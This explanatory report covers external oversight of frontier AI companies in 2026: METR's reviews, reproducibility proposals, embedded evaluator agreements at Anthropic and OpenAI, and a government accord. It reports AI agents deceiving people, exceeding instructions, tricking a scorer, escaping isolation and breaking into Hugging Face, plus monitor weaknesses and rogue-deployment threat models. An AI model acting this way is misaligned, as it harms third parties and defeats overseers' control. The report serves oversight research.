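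METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did best when success was easy to check, and were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power.

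METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and METR investigated that incident too.

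METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour, the kind of evidence it had criticised Anthropic for relying on. It used public reports, incidents that companies had disclosed to it privately, and its own experience of agents cheating. This partly avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, but it depends on companies noticing and sharing incidents.

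METR also thinks it makes more sense to assess a company periodically than to assess one model at its public release. Companies use their newest models internally first, so some of the risk METR studied exists before a release and would remain if the company never released the model. A periodic report can cover this risk, though it can go out of date quickly.

### Claims that outsiders can't rerun

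METR can publish its opinion of confidential evidence, but other researchers can't repeat the tests. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers usually share their code and data when they report a score on a standard image-recognition test, but a company that reports finding no dangerous ability in a model may publish little more than a paragraph.

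Vishwarupe and colleagues cite as evidence the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about their models, and none adequately disclosed how much of its test material was also in the training data.

Overlap between training and test data can make a safety test misleading. Suppose a model refuses 94 of 100 harmful requests, but its developer used 60 of them in training and the model refuses all 60. It then refuses only 34 of the 40 unfamiliar requests, a failure rate of 15% rather than 6%. Someone who sees only the total can't detect the higher rate. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a developer with a low score could still have tested its models well.

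### Three levels of disclosure

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to set rules for papers that claim a frontier model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. Authors would list each such claim and the evidence needed to check it. They would also state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure.

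One claim, adapted from an invented example in the paper, is that a model's answers to 2,400 questions about dangerous weapons place it below a danger threshold. Disclosure at the public level would include the questions, the grading instructions, the code and the exact version number, so other researchers could repeat the test. The claim would then count as ordinary scientific evidence. But some of the questions might be dangerous to publish.

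At the controlled level, a confidential panel would examine this material, and the paper would include the panel's public statement. In the invented example, the panel finds the claim adequately supported but adds three warnings. The automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of answers. The testing did not give the model tools that would let it act as an agent, or include a check on whether it recognised the test.

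The 8% error rate could change the result if the grader's count was close to the threshold. If the rate held for all 2,400 answers, the grader would have misjudged 192. Suppose the threshold was 480 dangerous answers and the grader counted 400. If it had wrongly passed 140 dangerous answers and wrongly flagged 52 harmless ones, the true number would be 488, above the threshold. If it had counted only 100, the true number would be at most 292, even if all 192 errors were dangerous answers it had passed.

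If not even a confidential panel could see the evidence, the claim would fall under the restricted level. A paper could mention the test as background, but not use it to argue that the model was below the threshold or ready for release. A paper whose main result depended on such a claim would not qualify as an empirical safety paper at NeurIPS.

The proposal's biggest weakness is that companies don't have to publish at NeurIPS. Anthropic, for example, put its risk reports on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even in confidence is informative. These arguments may persuade a company that wants academic recognition for a particular result, but stricter rules could also lead it to submit less safety research.

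The rules could be hard on academics too. A university group that tests a company's model through the public service could be as open as possible and still fall short, because it may not know exactly which version it used and can't make the company keep that version available.

Independent experts are also scarce. The proposed panel would have five to seven members, who could not review work by their co-authors from the past five years. Academic members could not have received money from a frontier AI company in the past two years. The panel would review at most five papers a year at first, each taking 40 to 60 hours. Confidential material could leak, and reviewers might grow too close to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose fixed terms and records of who opened which files. These measures would make misconduct easier to trace but would not increase the number of independent experts.

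Repeating a test also doesn't establish that it measures the right thing. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test will probably behave well again when somebody reruns the test. Authors would have to mention this uncertainty but would not have to resolve it.

### How this differs from journal review

METR's reviews of Anthropic already resemble the controlled level, since outside reviewers saw confidential evidence and published an opinion on it. The reviews differ from ordinary peer review in several ways.

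| | Journal or conference review | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Editors or area chairs choose the reviewers and try to avoid close ties with the authors | Anthropic asked METR, which takes no payment but needs the company's permission to see its evidence |
| Access | The paper, and sometimes its code and data | Complete drafts, some internal documents and answers from staff, not all of which METR could verify |
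| Publicity | Reviews often stay confidential, though some conferences publish them | METR published its full reviews, including its disagreements |
| Power to block | Editors or program chairs can reject the paper | METR could not block a report or a model, but Anthropic could block METR's 2026 reviews |

Anthropic had a general veto over publishing both 2026 reviews, not just a right to remove secrets. It did not use the veto, and its checks led METR to reword only one minor point, in the review of the Opus 4.6 report. METR says the process is still a pilot and that it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

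An unfavourable review could still embarrass a company or give regulators a reason to ask questions. But METR could directly influence a release only if it received the report beforehand and the company had to wait for the review, either by law or because it had agreed to.

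## Evaluators working inside AI companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended on what the company chose to show it and which questions the company agreed to answer. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to its systems, documents or staff, and so has a better chance of finding something the company left out or never noticed. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators.

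### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and many agents with an impossible task looked for ways to trick the automated scorer instead. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

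About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently hoping to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

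Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid their actions. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were still inside its own infrastructure then.

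The three evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts for the third visit, found by a simple search for the message board's address. To check whether this larger set was complete, which nobody could have done from a finished report, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

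They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But they could not run the main model involved and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. The Decoder reported that METR had proposed much wider access for investigations like this in July, including running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents.

Wijk and colleagues also had too much to read. The board held about 63,000 messages besides the files. If three people had read them for eight hours a day on all six days, they would have had about eight seconds for each message and no time for the transcripts. The team therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the attackers. The team noticed no lies in the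 agents' analysis but was not confident it would have caught one.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The report states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Its authors took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. They revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They also acknowledged that they did not want to deter companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redaction decisions (The Indian Express), so readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

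### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to the company's systems. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training, according to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly promised "independent evaluators with employee-like access" too.

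The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Amodei gave two main reasons for his new caution: the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing ability to improve itself. Three days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, accusing the company of acting irresponsibly.

### What earlier evaluators could see and publish

Evaluators had already worked inside both companies for short periods. METR (2026) described in March how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. Anthropic gave this person substantial access and made its own staff available for questions. The exercise uncovered several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff received a copy, with parts removed.

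METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but only on OpenAI's premises, with an escort and on the company's devices. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

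OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently reveal anything it redacted. Outsiders know that the exercise found real flaws but can't judge how serious they were. Still, both exercises led a company to change its safeguards, and no one has shown that most of the reviews of published papers did as much.

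### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for strict control over what evaluators published, according to two anonymous Reuters sources. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company staff watch evaluators at work, and another was to bar embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once.

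Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its talks. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while reports by new evaluators would need its approval until the two sides had established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that it redacted confidential information as standard practice.

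The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR sorts confidential information into six levels, from public to internally siloed, and limits who can see the most sensitive material (METR, 2026). But attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk of a leak would justify removing a training method from a report, but not the conclusion that a safeguard had failed.

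Evaluators and other researchers set out minimum conditions in an open letter on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it that day, including Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. The letter calls for evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. It also sets three financial conditions, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

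### Anthropic's three levels

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted six METR employees. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

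Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what was redacted. Earlier in the year, Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews entirely.

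METR has the highest of the three levels of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly.

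Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty would test models and their safeguards, including by trying to make the models misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported in September that Faculty's staff would have access "comparable to an employee's", but that Anthropic and Accenture were still working out the details. In October Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with less access and fewer rights to publish.

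Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. The open letter does not forbid a fee that is independent of the evaluator's findings. Its condition about other business is harder for Accenture, Faculty's parent company, to meet, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. If much of that work involves Anthropic's models, a damaging report by Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales.

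METR again works without payment from AI companies, and says it takes no money from their executives either. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's 2026 reviews are some evidence of its independence, because it criticised Anthropic's arguments in detail, though it agreed each time that the risk was very low.

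Most of what is known about the six researchers' access comes from Anthropic's promises. On 23 November, more than five weeks after the announcement, METR's list of publications contained nothing labelled as the team's work. METR had published reviews of two sections of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it listed both as external reviews. The terms are much better than those of the earlier exercises, but it will not be clear whether Anthropic will keep to them until there is a report it dislikes.

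### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the week California sued it over the Hugging Face incident and others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator's access depends on its assignment. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length.

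| Evaluator | Subject | Length or extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Findings, after redactions |
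| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Continuing work with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions.

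A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company decide whether Apollo can publish facts that exist only in employees' memories, such as what a manager said in a meeting.

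OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). So an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing can't safely go to Apollo. In October METR had asked companies to allow private interviews with staff.

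Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its main point about METR comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research had also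 asked for more. According to its own summary, it argued on 8 November that embedded evaluators need "persistent, deep access", and a four-month project is too short to meet that standard.

Goodfire's position is the least independent. It will use its own software to help OpenAI find faults in training runs and improve alignment. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but the public should not treat it as an audit.

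Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI could still extend the assignments, and it intends to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, with wider access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

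### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's treatment of its staff made critics more suspicious of the agreements. On 9 October it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

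The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the break-in, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni has said that outside evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access in the week of the dismissals, although Altman had already promised them access close to an employee's.

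The public would need the evidence from OpenAI's investigation to judge between these accounts. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, including secrets shared with an evaluator. But whatever the reason, OpenAI's remaining employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with outside evaluators. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Some employees may now keep quiet even with evaluators OpenAI has approved.

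### The White House Accord and legal duties

OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of oversight:

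- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, give it a narrow assignment, and still claim to have complied.

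The companies later agreed to some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have the board committees, made up of their own directors, meet by then to review compliance.

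Existing laws are vague about outside assessment. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what this means in practice, and that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

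Anthropic has proposed a stronger law. According to The Decoder, it would require developers of the most powerful models to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Faculty, which Anthropic chose and pays directly, might not qualify under this proposal, depending on how lawmakers defined a financial tie.

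### How much can a few insiders change?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can give the bank orders, and the bank doesn't choose them.

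The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's point about team size, since three people could not read the records of a single incident without AI help. Yet one or two people found new weaknesses in each company's monitoring within three weeks. Small teams can evidently find serious problems in a limited area, but they can't give much assurance about the areas they didn't reach. A report that finds nothing wrong is therefore far less informative than one that finds a fault.

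For the same reason, it matters who decides where a small team looks. Apollo's narrow assignment is easier to test than a general verdict that a company is careful, because its four claims are specific enough for evidence to contradict them. But a company can choose claims that it expects the evaluator to confirm. METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, though only within one training run. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing a list of the questions that the company refused to let it study.

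Evaluators who fund their own work still need the company's permission to get access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigators of the break-in acknowledged that the same was true of their own report. If a government or a common fund assigned evaluators, as Anthropic suggests for the long term, a company could no longer replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one.

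None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop or delay a release. Amodei seemed to promise something close to this in his September essay, where he wrote that companies should take enough time to make models safe "and for third party evaluators to confirm this". Defenders of the current arrangements can reply that publicity and early warnings also work, and OpenAI's fixes after the July and August exercise are evidence for that. But a company that disagrees with an evaluator can release the model anyway and answer the criticism later. The accord's board committees could do more, because they are supposed to receive the outside auditor's reports and ensure that the company fixes the problems the auditor finds. A committee could refuse to approve a release until it had read the report, though the accord doesn't require it to.
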